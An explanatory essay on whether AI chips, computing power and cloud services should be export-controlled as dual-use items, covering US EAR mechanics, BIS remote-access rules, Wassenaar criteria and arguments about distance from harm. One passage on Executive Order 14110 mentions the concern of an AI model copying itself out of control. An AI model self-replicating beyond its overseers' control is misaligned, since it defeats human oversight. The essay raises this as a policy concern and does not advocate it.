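# Should AI Chips, Computing Power and Cloud Services Be Export-Controlled as Dual-Use Items?

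## How export controls work and what AI computing consists of

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a licence from its government before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Some cover weapons, and others cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools or certain chemicals. In October 2022 the United States brought the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence under its dual-use rules, mainly to limit China's access to them, and it has revised those rules repeatedly since. Companies, lawyers and officials still argue over whether the processors belong there. The question is harder for computing power that a customer rents over a network, because no hardware crosses a border.

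In the United States, the State Department licenses arms exports, the Treasury runs financial sanctions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). American rules matter most for AI hardware, partly because American companies design most of the leading chips and partly because the rules apply to those chips wherever they go.

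### One shipment, from classification to licence

Imagine a company in Texas that wants to sell a thousand servers full of AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. BIS's *Part 732*, the portion of the EAR that guides exporters through the rest, boils the company's obligations down to a handful of facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (There is a fifth, about what else the buyer does, which catches people who finance or ship goods for weapons programmes.)

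The company first looks for the server on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Fast AI chips come under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, and technical thresholds determine which products are fast enough to count. The company classifies the item itself. It can ask BIS for a ruling, but if it gets the classification wrong, it still needs the required licence. Items under BIS's jurisdiction that are not on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99.

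The exporter next checks the destination. For most entries, this means consulting the Country Chart, a grid with countries down one side and reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, along the top. An "X" in the relevant cell means that the sale needs a licence. For AI chips, BIS writes the destinations directly into the regulations, and it recently added Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, lists Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with an unacceptable risk of diversion, where goods end up with someone other than the declared buyer. Sending the same servers to a Norwegian company in Norway would not require a licence on this ground.

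Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on who owns the buyer. If the Malaysian operator has an American parent, the new requirement for Malaysia does not apply so long as the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the November rule. If the parent is in Beijing, the sale needs a licence, and would need one even if the servers were going to Norway. That requirement applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance in May.

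Export controls also depend on how an item will be used. BIS prohibits unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, and it restricts exports for certain supercomputers, for chipmaking and for military users in particular countries. Many of these rules apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under the EAR includes awareness that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid these rules by declining to ask.

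Lawyers sort the resulting rules by what triggers them. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the usual scheme:

- A list-based control applies because of the item's technical description. The entry for AI chips is one.
- An end-user control applies because of who is buying. The main American example is the Entity List, a register of companies, institutions and people whose activities the government considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Huawei is on it.
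- An end-use control applies because of what the buyer will do, and it can catch items that appear on no list. An ordinary EAR99 pump needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant.

CSIS also lists services controls, which restrict what American people and firms may do for someone else even when the goods involved are not controlled. Until October 2022, BIS mostly applied these controls to help with weapons of mass destruction. It then extended them to Americans supporting advanced chip production in China, reasoning that such help could amount to support for weapons programmes.

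If the Texas company does need a licence, it first checks whether a standing exception covers the sale. If none does, it applies to BIS, which often consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. *AI Export Controls*, from the Washington policy institute American Action Forum, describes rounds of requests and referrals that can delay approval. BIS publishes a review policy to guide decisions for each class of item and buyer. The policy might be a presumption of denial (BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can overcome it) or a case-by-case review.

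In January 2026 BIS moved one class of chips from the harsher policy to the milder one for buyers in China and Macau. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The notice also sets conditions, some of which concern people who would only use the chips remotely. The buyer must run know-your-customer checks, which establish who its own customers are, to prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also submit a list of remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

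### After delivery, and goods made abroad

Suppose BIS approves the sale and the servers reach Malaysia. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, an item of US origin remains subject to the EAR wherever it is. If the operator sells a hundred of the servers to a firm in Vietnam, the sale is a re-export, and the questions about item, destination, recipient and use apply again. If it sells them to a neighbour in Kuala Lumpur, the sale is a transfer within the country, which the EAR defines as a change in end use or end user inside the same foreign country. The inclusion of end use matters a good deal for data centres, because a server's use can change while it stays in the same place.

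A shipment that passes through Singapore on its way to Shanghai is legally an export to China, though such routing may help evaders in practice. An export can also take place inside the United States. A company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in an Ohio laboratory has made a "deemed export" to that person's country.

The explanation so far applies to American products, but most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and firms in several countries build them into servers. Two rules extend the EAR to foreign-made goods.

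Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few under the tightest US restrictions, such as Iran and Cuba. A German machine worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of controlled American parts would therefore fall under the EAR if sold to Iran, but not, under this rule, if sold to Brazil. The seller calculates the share and keeps the records. For some goods BIS has set the threshold at zero, so any controlled American content is enough. Morrison Foerster reads the November 2026 rule as having that effect for AI chips when the seller knows that they will go to a data centre whose service to Chinese companies requires a licence.

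The foreign direct product rule looks instead at the tools that made the product, and the value of American content is irrelevant to it. The version for advanced computing, as BIS sets it out, has two steps:

1. The item must come from American know-how in one of two ways. Either it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as chip-design programs, or it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. Testing equipment counts as essential.
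2. The item must be of a listed kind, chiefly the AI chips of 3A090 and the computers of 4A090.

If both conditions hold, the chip is subject to the EAR, whatever its destination. A London firm could design a chip with American software, have a Taiwanese foundry make it on a line with American machines, and sell it to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur. No American company is a party to that sale and the chip never enters the United States, yet the seller must work through the same questions as the company in Texas.

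BIS has jurisdiction over any item subject to the EAR, and the exporter must check whether the item needs a licence. This jurisdiction is enormous. CSIS examined a parallel rule for chipmaking machines that contain American-origin circuits and concluded that it treats effectively all chips on earth as American, because it also counts chips made on US machines. This conclusion describes the rule's legal reach and does not establish how many of those chips BIS could trace.

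### From chip to trained model

An AI chip is a processor built to do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. It grew out of the graphics processor, which researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012, at the start of the "deep learning era" (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). "Compute" is the field's shorthand for the calculating capacity these chips supply.

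That capacity is used for training and inference. Training sets an AI model's weights, which are its internal numbers, by running huge amounts of data through it, and is the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Each use needs far less calculation than training, but a company may run many copies of the model at once for millions of people. The same chips can do both.

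Leading AI models are trained on many chips spread across many servers. A chain of products and services connects the chips to the finished model, and how far export control law applies at each point depends on what is transferred there.

| Link | What it is | What the customer pays for | Who then holds the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A processor, usually packaged with fast memory | The part itself | Usually a server maker |
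| Server | A computer with several AI chips, often eight | The machine | A cloud provider, an AI developer or another data-centre user |
| Cluster | Many servers, networked to work as a single system | Servers and network equipment | The owner of the servers |
| Data centre | The building, with its power and cooling | The building, or space and electricity in it | The owner of the servers, who may be a tenant |
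| Cloud service | Use of chips over a network | Time on the chips | The cloud provider |
| Trained model | A file of weights and the software to run it | Answers from the model, or a copy of the file | Whoever runs the model |

Export law is used to dealing with the links in the chain down to the data centre, because they involve physical goods that a buyer takes possession of and installs. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through hardware for the same reason. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, and one person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's. Sellers can withhold chips, however, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that hardware controls miss some dangers, since a specialised military system may need little compute.

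The cloud service breaks the pattern, because it separates use from possession. A customer in Shenzhen can pay for time on chips in Johor, train a model on them and download the resulting file, while the provider keeps every piece of hardware and no server moves. American Action Forum described this, before the November 2026 rule, as a gap that let foreign companies avoid buying restricted chips at all. BIS has now closed part of it. Its new rule reaches some remote use, by requiring a licence for chips that go to data centres supplying large amounts of compute to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and BIS (2026) presented this as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. (The agency now writes "super intelligence" where its older rules had "artificial intelligence", after an executive order. The chips are the same.)

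### Three questions that need separate answers

An item is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, but that does not settle whether a government should control it. The EAR, for example, exclude most published software, even when it has military uses, because requiring a licence for something anyone can download would achieve very little.

Whether export controls on an item would do any good depends on facts outside the item, such as who else makes it, how easily smugglers can move it, how much a foreign military would gain from it, and how much the restriction would harm the country imposing it. Two people can therefore agree that an AI chip is dual-use but disagree about whether controlling it would help.

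A government that wants to keep computing power from a foreign army must then choose how to do it. It could put the chip on a control list, bar sales to the army's suppliers, prohibit particular uses, or place duties on the cloud providers that rent the chips out. These controls can change without any change in the chip itself. Between December 2025 and February 2026, BIS changed the terms on which it would consider licensing the H200 for export to China, although the chip's speed and possible uses were the same and it still needed a licence.

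## What makes an item dual-use

American and European law define "dual-use" in similar words. *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind those regulations, adds "law-enforcement-related applications" in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, so a fingerprint scanner could qualify even if it had no military use. Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) covers items that "can be used for both civil and military purposes", along with anything that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. It also covers tools specially designed for covert surveillance of people, which may need an export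 licence because the buyer might use them for internal repression, a human rights concern more than a military one.

The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), under which 42 states keep common lists of arms and dual-use items, uses selection criteria instead of a definition of "dual-use". Controlled items are supposed to be "major or key elements" in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities, which is a much stricter test than having a possible military use.

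The dual-use label matters less in American law than the public argument suggests. The EAR cover "any item warranting control" that no other agency exclusively controls and no exclusion covers, whether or not it is dual-use. If Nvidia could prove that one of its chips had no military application, it would have a strong policy argument against a licence requirement, but the chip would still be under BIS's jurisdiction. The Act does tie controls to purposes, including preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing terrorism and keeping items out of military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies.

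In the EU, the dual-use label sets the scope of the whole regime, but most dual-use items can be exported freely. Exporters need authorisation for those listed in an annex to the regulation. The rest face mainly end-use controls, which apply, for instance, when the authorities have told an exporter that the goods may be meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

### The same phrase in other fields

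Ethicists and life scientists usually use "dual use" in another sense, for work that people could use for good or for harm. The philosopher Martin Hähnel treats this as the general, colloquial sense in *Conceptualizing dual use* (2024). The US National Institutes of Health use a version of it for "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The two senses differ because harmful uses and military uses aren't always the same. Few people would call it harmful for a navy to forecast the weather on a commercial chip, even though that is a military use. If a gang runs an extortion scheme on the same chip, the use is harmful but not military.

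*The Limits of Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2018), an essay on neuroscience that discusses the NIH definition, also argues against dividing uses into civil and military. Its reasons are that soldiers now do security work at home, and that it is hard to separate what ordinary university research contributes to weapons from what defence-funded projects do. The essay recommends that regulators look for specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and war.

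AI policy also uses the term "dual-use", but in a different sense. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used "dual-use foundation models" to mean general-purpose AI models with dangerous potential. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 think-tank brief, lists developing biological weapons, exploiting software flaws and self-replication among the capabilities that concerned the order's drafters. This sense is closer to the ethicists', since a model that copied itself out of control would be dangerous whether or not any army had it. The order imposed reporting duties for these models but did not require export licences.

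In the law of war, lawyers use "dual-use object" to mean something that serves both an army and civilians, such as a bridge or power station. An attacker may target one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in comparison. This judgement concerns a particular structure at a particular moment in a war, and does not depend on whether its contents are export-controlled. A data centre could become a lawful target even if anyone may export the processors inside it.

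American defence procurement has a separate definition of "dual-use", which has no bearing on who needs an export licence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for that field applies the term to products, services and processes that can meet both military and non-military requirements. A cloud service would qualify almost automatically.

### From a loose definition to a list

Even in the export-control sense, the bare definition excludes hardly anything, since soldiers as well as civilians use boots, flour and spreadsheets. Hähnel warns that a list based on potential for harm alone could extend to knives. Håvard Rustad Markussen makes the same complaint in *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (2025), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, and suggests that policymakers consider retiring the concept. The complaint is fairer to the definition than to the system as a whole, because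 governments don't require licences for everything it covers.

The philosopher John Forge would make some of the selection part of the definition. He counts an item as dual-use if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a sufficiently high risk that people can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that they can use it in an improvised one. This excludes boots and flour, but someone still has to decide how much risk is sufficient.

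Wassenaar's members make that decision for conventional arms by first considering whether the item is a major or key element of military capability. The criteria do not fix how many steps may lie between the item and a weapon. Members then evaluate four further points:

- **Foreign availability:** whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the arrangement.
- **Control:** whether governments can control its export effectively.
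- **Specification:** whether they can describe it clearly and objectively.
- **Overlap:** whether another regime already controls it, in which case Wassenaar normally leaves it alone.

The four criteria concern whether a control would work and whether anyone needs a new one, not how dangerous the item is. They date from 1994 and were amended in 2004 and 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still includes them beside the lists that members agreed in December 2025, although Russia often blocks consensus on changes.

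*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans 2009), an Oxford thesis based on interviews and internal documents, reproduces a proposal that shows how a member state applied the criteria. In 2007 the state wanted tighter limits on fibre lasers, and proposed cutting the list's threshold for one class of efficient laser from 100 watts to 5 watts where the beam had a very narrow bandwidth. It argued that these lasers were small and efficient enough to run on batteries, so they could be used in a portable weapon to dazzle people, especially anyone looking through a magnifying sight. It also said that they were available only in the United States and that no other regime controlled them. Under controllability it said only that the lasers had gone on sale in October 2006 and nobody yet knew how many there were, so a state could submit a proposal that left one criterion largely unanswered.

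The wattage and bandwidth matter because Wassenaar's drafting guidelines, which Evans obtained, call for dual-use items to be described by measurable parameters. Weapons go on a separate munitions list because they are specially designed for military use. For dual-use items, the guidelines discourage any description that depends on the end use, and they cite one of Wassenaar's own entries, which exempted certain microcircuits for civilian cars and trains, as an example of this fault. An entry for AI chips that followed the guidelines would have to describe a property such as speed, rather than a use such as training military models.

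American law has another set of factors, for what the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* describes as technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Government departments identify them together, with a period for public comment, and must take into account:

- how far foreign countries are developing the technology;
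- what export controls may do to its development in the United States;
- how effective controls would be in limiting its spread abroad.

When setting the level of control, the Commerce Secretary also considers potential end uses and end users, and existing restrictions on particular countries. Unlike Wassenaar's published criteria, the American factors include the effect on domestic development. Evans found, however, that many Wassenaar members consult companies about harm to their own industry anyway. The American factors are considerations to weigh, and under the statute none of them alone rules out a control.

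UNC Research's *Critical and Emerging Technologies* reproduces the February 2024 version of the US federal list of critical and emerging technologies, which includes AI supercomputing, advanced cloud services and high-performance data centres. Inclusion on this list does not create a licence requirement, though its name makes it easy to mistake for a control list.

### How much depends on the user

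Evans's main finding is that the way officials define a technology depends "as much on the particular set of social relations" around it as on its tangible features. Some of this is ordinary bargaining. Members consider around 60 proposals in an average year, with limited time in expert meetings, and a government may hold back one contentious proposal to improve the chances of another. A former British official told Evans that the hardest decision was often when to act, because a government that waits for a technology to leave the universities may find that it has already entered the public domain. Members can also agree on the wording of an entry while disagreeing about what the technology is for. Physical properties such as a laser's power can be measured objectively, but the threshold for control is partly a compromise between people who want control and people who want sales.

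Hähnel takes a more philosophical approach, distinguishing goods that are dual-use because of what they are, because of what a particular person intends, or because of the relations between those who exchange them. He favours an account that combines all three, in which a good becomes dual-use when it lends itself to both good and bad uses and someone other than the designated user intends to misuse it. A licensing officer could not work from this account alone, because intentions are rarely visible at the time of export. Hähnel accepts that lists seem indispensable for export control, though he complains that they are incomplete, unwieldy and often unclear about why an item is included. The last complaint applies less to Wassenaar, which publishes its criteria. Hähnel's account helps explain why governments supplement their lists with end-use controls.

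The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two concepts to explain when rival states can monitor each other's use of a technology. *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper from OpenAI (Hickey, 2024), applies them to AI. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use. "Integration" is how widely and deeply both sectors have absorbed the technology. Monitoring is hardest when uses are difficult to tell apart and integration is high, because inspectors need a great deal of information and may expose military vulnerabilities in getting it. Civilian and military uses of compute are hard to tell apart because the same capacity can run a climate model or a simulation for military planning. Hickey still thinks compute offers more hope of telling the uses apart than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms.

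*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that distinguishability also depends on the country. Civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart where the state can direct private firms and where civilian and military industries are closely interwoven. The same chip would therefore raise more concern in China than in Norway. Since the 1990s, Washington's policy had been to approve dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refuse those that would directly and significantly help its military. Kot argues that American officials moved towards restrictions on the whole country as they found it harder to distinguish the two. Kot acknowledges the limits of a single case study, and evidence of what officials believed about Chinese firms does not establish how many of those firms supplied the military.

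The difficulty of distinguishing military from civilian use supports both sides of the argument over export controls on AI chips. If nobody can tell the two apart after delivery, a government has more reason to block the chips' export, but it will also block many chips that would only have been used for civilian work.

### Steel, a microscope, encryption and an AI chip

A dual-use list can include very common tools, and giving people access to one led to a prosecution in Norway. In December 2019 the authorities arrested a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology who had let four Iranian doctoral students use a scanning electron microscope. According to Markussen, such microscopes have been on sale since the 1960s and are standard equipment in materials laboratories everywhere. Norwegian law classes them as dual-use, partly because researchers can use them to study aluminium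 alloys for the centrifuges that enrich nuclear material. The microscope stayed in its laboratory, and the supposed export was knowledge of how to use it.

A district court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison. A higher court acquitted him, because using the microscope needed no licence where the work was basic research and the relevant knowledge was already public. By then the case had lasted four years and ended his academic career. Markussen would have officials apply those two tests before an item or a piece of knowledge becomes controllable. That seems sensible for laboratory know-how, but it would not help much with a physical product that only a few firms can make, since publishing a paper about a chip does not give readers the chip.

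Encryption is a different kind of precedent, because governments relaxed controls on it despite its obvious military value. Armies have used ciphers since at least Julius Caesar's time. In the 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher for business and unclassified official use, IBM supplied one, and commercial demand grew from there, as Evans recounts. The United States nevertheless treated most encryption software as a munition until 1996, when it moved commercial products to the Commerce Control List. In 2000 it let companies export retail encryption products to most destinations after a one-time technical review. Encryption was still as useful to armies, but the software was available around the world and anyone could copy it. Some controls remained, and in the 2007 Wassenaar list that Evans reproduces, the general exemption for over-the-counter software did not extend to encryption.

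The table applies Wassenaar's criteria to these two items, as well as to ordinary construction steel and an AI chip. The verdicts are judgement calls, and a licensing official might dispute several.

| Criterion | Ordinary steel | Scanning electron microscope | Encryption software | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major or key element of military capability | Doubtful: armies need it, but so does every builder | Weak: it helps people study materials for weapons | Yes, for secure communications | Disputed: military uses exist, but their importance is contested |
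| Hard to get outside member states | No: China, a non-member, is the largest producer | No: laboratories worldwide have them | No | Disputed: depends on Chinese chips and on American reach over Taiwan |
| Governments can control exports | Hardly, given the volume of trade | The machine, yes; knowledge of its use, hardly | Hardly: copying costs almost nothing | Disputed: few makers, but smuggling and remote use |
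| Clear, objective specification | Possible, but it would catch half the construction industry | Yes, for the machine | Yes, for example by key length | Yes, by processing performance |
| No other regime already covers it | Yes, for ordinary grades | Partly: the concern in Norway was nuclear | Yes | Yes, as of 2024 |

Steel also shows how a specification can limit controls to certain grades of a material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear-related exports, lists maraging steel, an extremely strong alloy that can be used in centrifuges, above a stated strength, but it does not list ordinary steel girders.

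AI chips best meet the criteria of measurability and ease of listing, since engineers can measure their performance and officials can write a threshold into a control list. No multilateral regime had explicitly classified the computing hardware used for advanced AI as dual-use when the Centre for Future Generations surveyed them in 2024. But the think tank also argues that treating every chip as dual-use "may be an overreaction", because the concern is large clusters, and several American universities hold only 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research. That is a fair criticism, although requiring licences only for large orders would encourage buyers to split them into many small ones.

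Kot reports that in October 2022 the United States argued that China's army had used supercomputers to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to analyse battlefield effects. If that is right, the chips have a military use and meet the legal definitions. This alone does not show that they are a major or key element of China's military capability. That depends on how much they add to what its army could do without them.

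On a literal reading of the foreign availability criterion, advanced AI chips are available outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, because Taiwan, their main source, is not a member. In practice, the foreign direct product rule gives BIS jurisdiction over these chips, and the current dispute is about China, whose firms design and make their own AI chips. How far Chinese chips can replace the restricted ones depends on their quality and quantity, and the answer can change within a year or two.

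People also disagree about how controllable these items are. Governments can withhold chips far more easily than encryption software, but in its November rule BIS treats diversion as a serious risk. Wassenaar's criterion refers to "the export of the goods" and does not address remote access.

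## Distance from harm: telling infrastructure from dual-use goods

Export control lists do not include electricity, although every weapons laboratory runs on it. Electricity is an input to almost everything, and a power company has little to do with what its customers build. If computing power is similar, the case for licensing AI chips looks weaker, even though armies use them. Wassenaar's criteria leave open how far an item can be from a weapon and still count as a major or key element of military capability.

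"Distance from harm" here means the number of further steps, inputs and decisions between an item and the injury it might help to cause. It is not a statutory term, and neither the EAR nor the EU regulation makes it a test. Writers who rely on the idea use different words for it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call restrictions on capabilities a blunt tool because they are "more causally distant from the downstream misuse" than later measures. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, want a higher bar for rules that burden people who are "not directly responsible" for a harm.

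### What distance consists of

Suppose a company sells an AI chip to a foreign weapons bureau that wants an AI model to help it design missiles. The chip is still many steps away from injuring anyone. Someone has to put it in a server, connect the server to others, train a model, adapt the model to missile design and run it. Engineers then have to test the results, a factory has to build the missile and an army has to fire it.

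The bureau also needs things that the chip company does not sell, such as test data, wind tunnels and experienced engineers. If any of these is harder to get than chips, it may be the better thing to control. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 case in which two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Controls on AI chips would have been useless here, since the program ran on a laptop. But a poisoner would still have had to make and spread one of the molecules, so controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis services might have stopped someone from using the list.

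People who call an item distant from harm usually also mean that few of its uses are harmful. How many uses count as harmful depends on who is judging. The cyber-policy scholar Herbert Lin observes in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* that people widely agree that anyone who uses a biological weapon is in the wrong, but have no such agreement about cyber weapons. A country regards its own espionage as beneficial and its rival's as harmful. Military AI is more like espionage than like biological weapons. The US government may count a Chinese missile simulation as a harmful use of a chip, while the Chinese government counts it as defence.

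Distance also matters less when the seller can foresee the harm, which is why end-use controls can apply even to an ordinary pump. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EAR have included such controls for weapons programmes for more than 30 years.

Finally, there may be a better place to intervene later on. Anderljung and Hazell set out a "Misuse Chain": someone acquires the capabilities, misuses them and causes harm, and others then respond. Measures late in the chain can take account of more facts, such as what a person actually did with a model. To compare measures, the paper multiplies two ratios:

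- **Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

The product is the harm prevented for each unit of good lost. (The paper's prose at one point defines targetedness the other way up, but the equation is the version that fits its argument.)

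Suppose, for illustration, that 1,010 customers want AI chips. Ten would misuse them, each doing 200 units of harm, and the other 1,000 would each do one unit of good. The value ratio is 10/1,000 × 200, or 2. A total ban affects everyone equally, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and it prevents two units of harm for every unit of good lost. If cloud providers instead check their customers, stopping six of the ten misusers and wrongly refusing 30 of the others, the targetedness ratio rises to 60 per cent divided by 3 per cent, or 20, and the product of the two ratios rises to 40. Adding a ban to these checks would prevent 800 units of harm from the remaining four misusers but lose 970 units of good from the remaining ordinary customers, so it would not be worthwhile, even though a ban would be worthwhile without the checks.

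This comparison assumes that a government can act at the later stage, which an exporting government often cannot do. American police can arrest a fraudster in Ohio but cannot inspect a weapons laboratory in China. The sale may therefore be the last step an exporting government can control, even if it comes early in the chain. Anderljung and Hazell accept that early controls are easier to justify where later ones would not work, and they explain the American chip controls partly on this basis.

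### How existing law grades items by closeness

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their very close relatives, according to the *Introduction* to the rules for industry from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that people can use to make weapons and that also have peaceful industrial uses, though industry does not produce them in large quantities. One ground for listing a chemical there is that it may serve as an ingredient in a reaction at the "final stage" of making a more dangerous one, according to the *Guide to Schedules* (2018) from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in bulk, according to the Indian authority's *Annexure on Chemicals*.

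The schedules only partly rank chemicals by their distance from harm. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. Very few steps lie between a cylinder of phosgene and a death, but it is in the most lightly regulated schedule because so much of industry depends on it. The schedules therefore reflect the share of innocent uses as well as closeness to harm.

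Nuclear exporters keep two lists. The first covers equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. That wording appears in *INFCIRC/209/Rev.4*, in which governments notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of their export policies. The second covers dual-use goods, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* put in a separate part. It can include a machine tool whose maker never considered nuclear uses. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2000) define the concern as whether these goods could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to fuel-cycle work outside international inspection.

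Officials can often recognise the specially made items from their construction. Laboratories and dairies also use centrifuges, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's export licensing rules in the *Code of Federal Regulations* describe the controlled type as a thin-walled cylinder, 75 to 650 millimetres across, that spins in a vacuum at about 300 metres per second or more, with internal parts that other centrifuges lack.

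The EAR use a similar phrase, "specially designed", in many list entries. The definition first covers any item whose development gave it the properties responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance, and any part for use in or with a listed item. It then excludes ordinary parts, such as screws, and parts equivalent to those in uncontrolled products already in production. A standard bolt in a military radar stays uncontrolled even though it is physically very close to the weapon system, because nobody made it for that purpose and anyone can buy another.

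None of these regimes exempts an item just because it is distant from harm. They also consider what the item was designed for, how much it would contribute to that harm, and how much ordinary trade a control would disrupt. The American entry for AI chips relies mainly on measured performance, so it can cover a chip that was not designed for military use. In that respect, the entry is closer to the nuclear dual-use list than to the list of items especially designed for nuclear work.

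### The infrastructure argument

The case for leaving compute alone because it is infrastructure can be set out in four steps:

1. General-purpose inputs lie many steps from any injury.
2. Controls on distant inputs mostly burden innocent users.
3. Compute is a general-purpose input of this kind.
4. Governments should therefore treat compute as they treat electricity or telecommunications, and put controls closer to the harm.

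Kapoor and Narayanan defend much of this reasoning, though mainly for AI models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models, but that this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which would work whatever software the terrorist used. They do not conclude that chips should be exempt, however. In a later essay, they call chip export controls "a modest intervention", of a kind countries routinely use to maintain a lead, but doubt that such controls can keep dangerous capabilities scarce for more than a few months.

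Lin does not extend his argument to information technology as a whole. He says the whole field is not dual-use, just as nobody would logically classify all of physics or biology that way. All three support a broad range of applications, and only some of those raise concern. Criminals use pencils and walkie-talkies, but the public does not worry about either. Lin adds that if information technology is a general medium for expressing thought, it is hard to imagine governing it meaningfully.

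In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter cite Lin as contrasting information technology with physics, biology and chemistry, but Lin's text treats physics and biology as parallel cases. The contrast is closer to a view they describe themselves, that information technology mainly serves communication and data processing and cannot directly injure people as weapons of mass destruction can. That is a reasonable way to distinguish a computer from a nerve agent, but a weaker way to distinguish it from a centrifuge, which does not directly injure anyone either.

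Lin's point counts against requiring a licence for "computing", but much less against a control-list entry for one kind of processor above a stated speed, because such a processor is a product rather than a field. Lin writes about programs designed to damage or penetrate other people's computers, and an AI chip is not designed for that. Someone who adopted his approach might therefore prefer to control particular military applications, which would be the better-targeted policy if an exporting government could observe them.

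General-purpose inputs are, almost by definition, many steps from any injury, but governments already control the export of some goods that are just as distant. Workers have to mine natural uranium, purify it, convert it to a gas, enrich it, turn it into metal and build a bomb around it, yet governments control its export above small quantities. Centrifuges are a few steps closer to harm, and governments control them more strictly. Anyone building a uranium bomb needs uranium and some way to enrich it, few countries can supply enrichment equipment, and the potential harm is enormous. An exemption for items many steps from harm would have let through the goods that nuclear controls were set up to stop.

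The claim that controls on distant inputs mostly burden innocent users is harder to dispute. Most buyers of AI chips want to run businesses or do research. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that a blanket ban has to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers as well as the target itself, so the burden spreads to customers whom nobody suspects. The size of that burden depends on how a government writes the rule. A requirement based on the buyer's headquarters does not affect most Norwegian companies, but one based on chip performance and applied to every destination would. A high share of innocent buyers also does not by itself make a control unjustified. In the invented example above, 99 per cent of customers were harmless, and the ban was still justified until a better measure was available.

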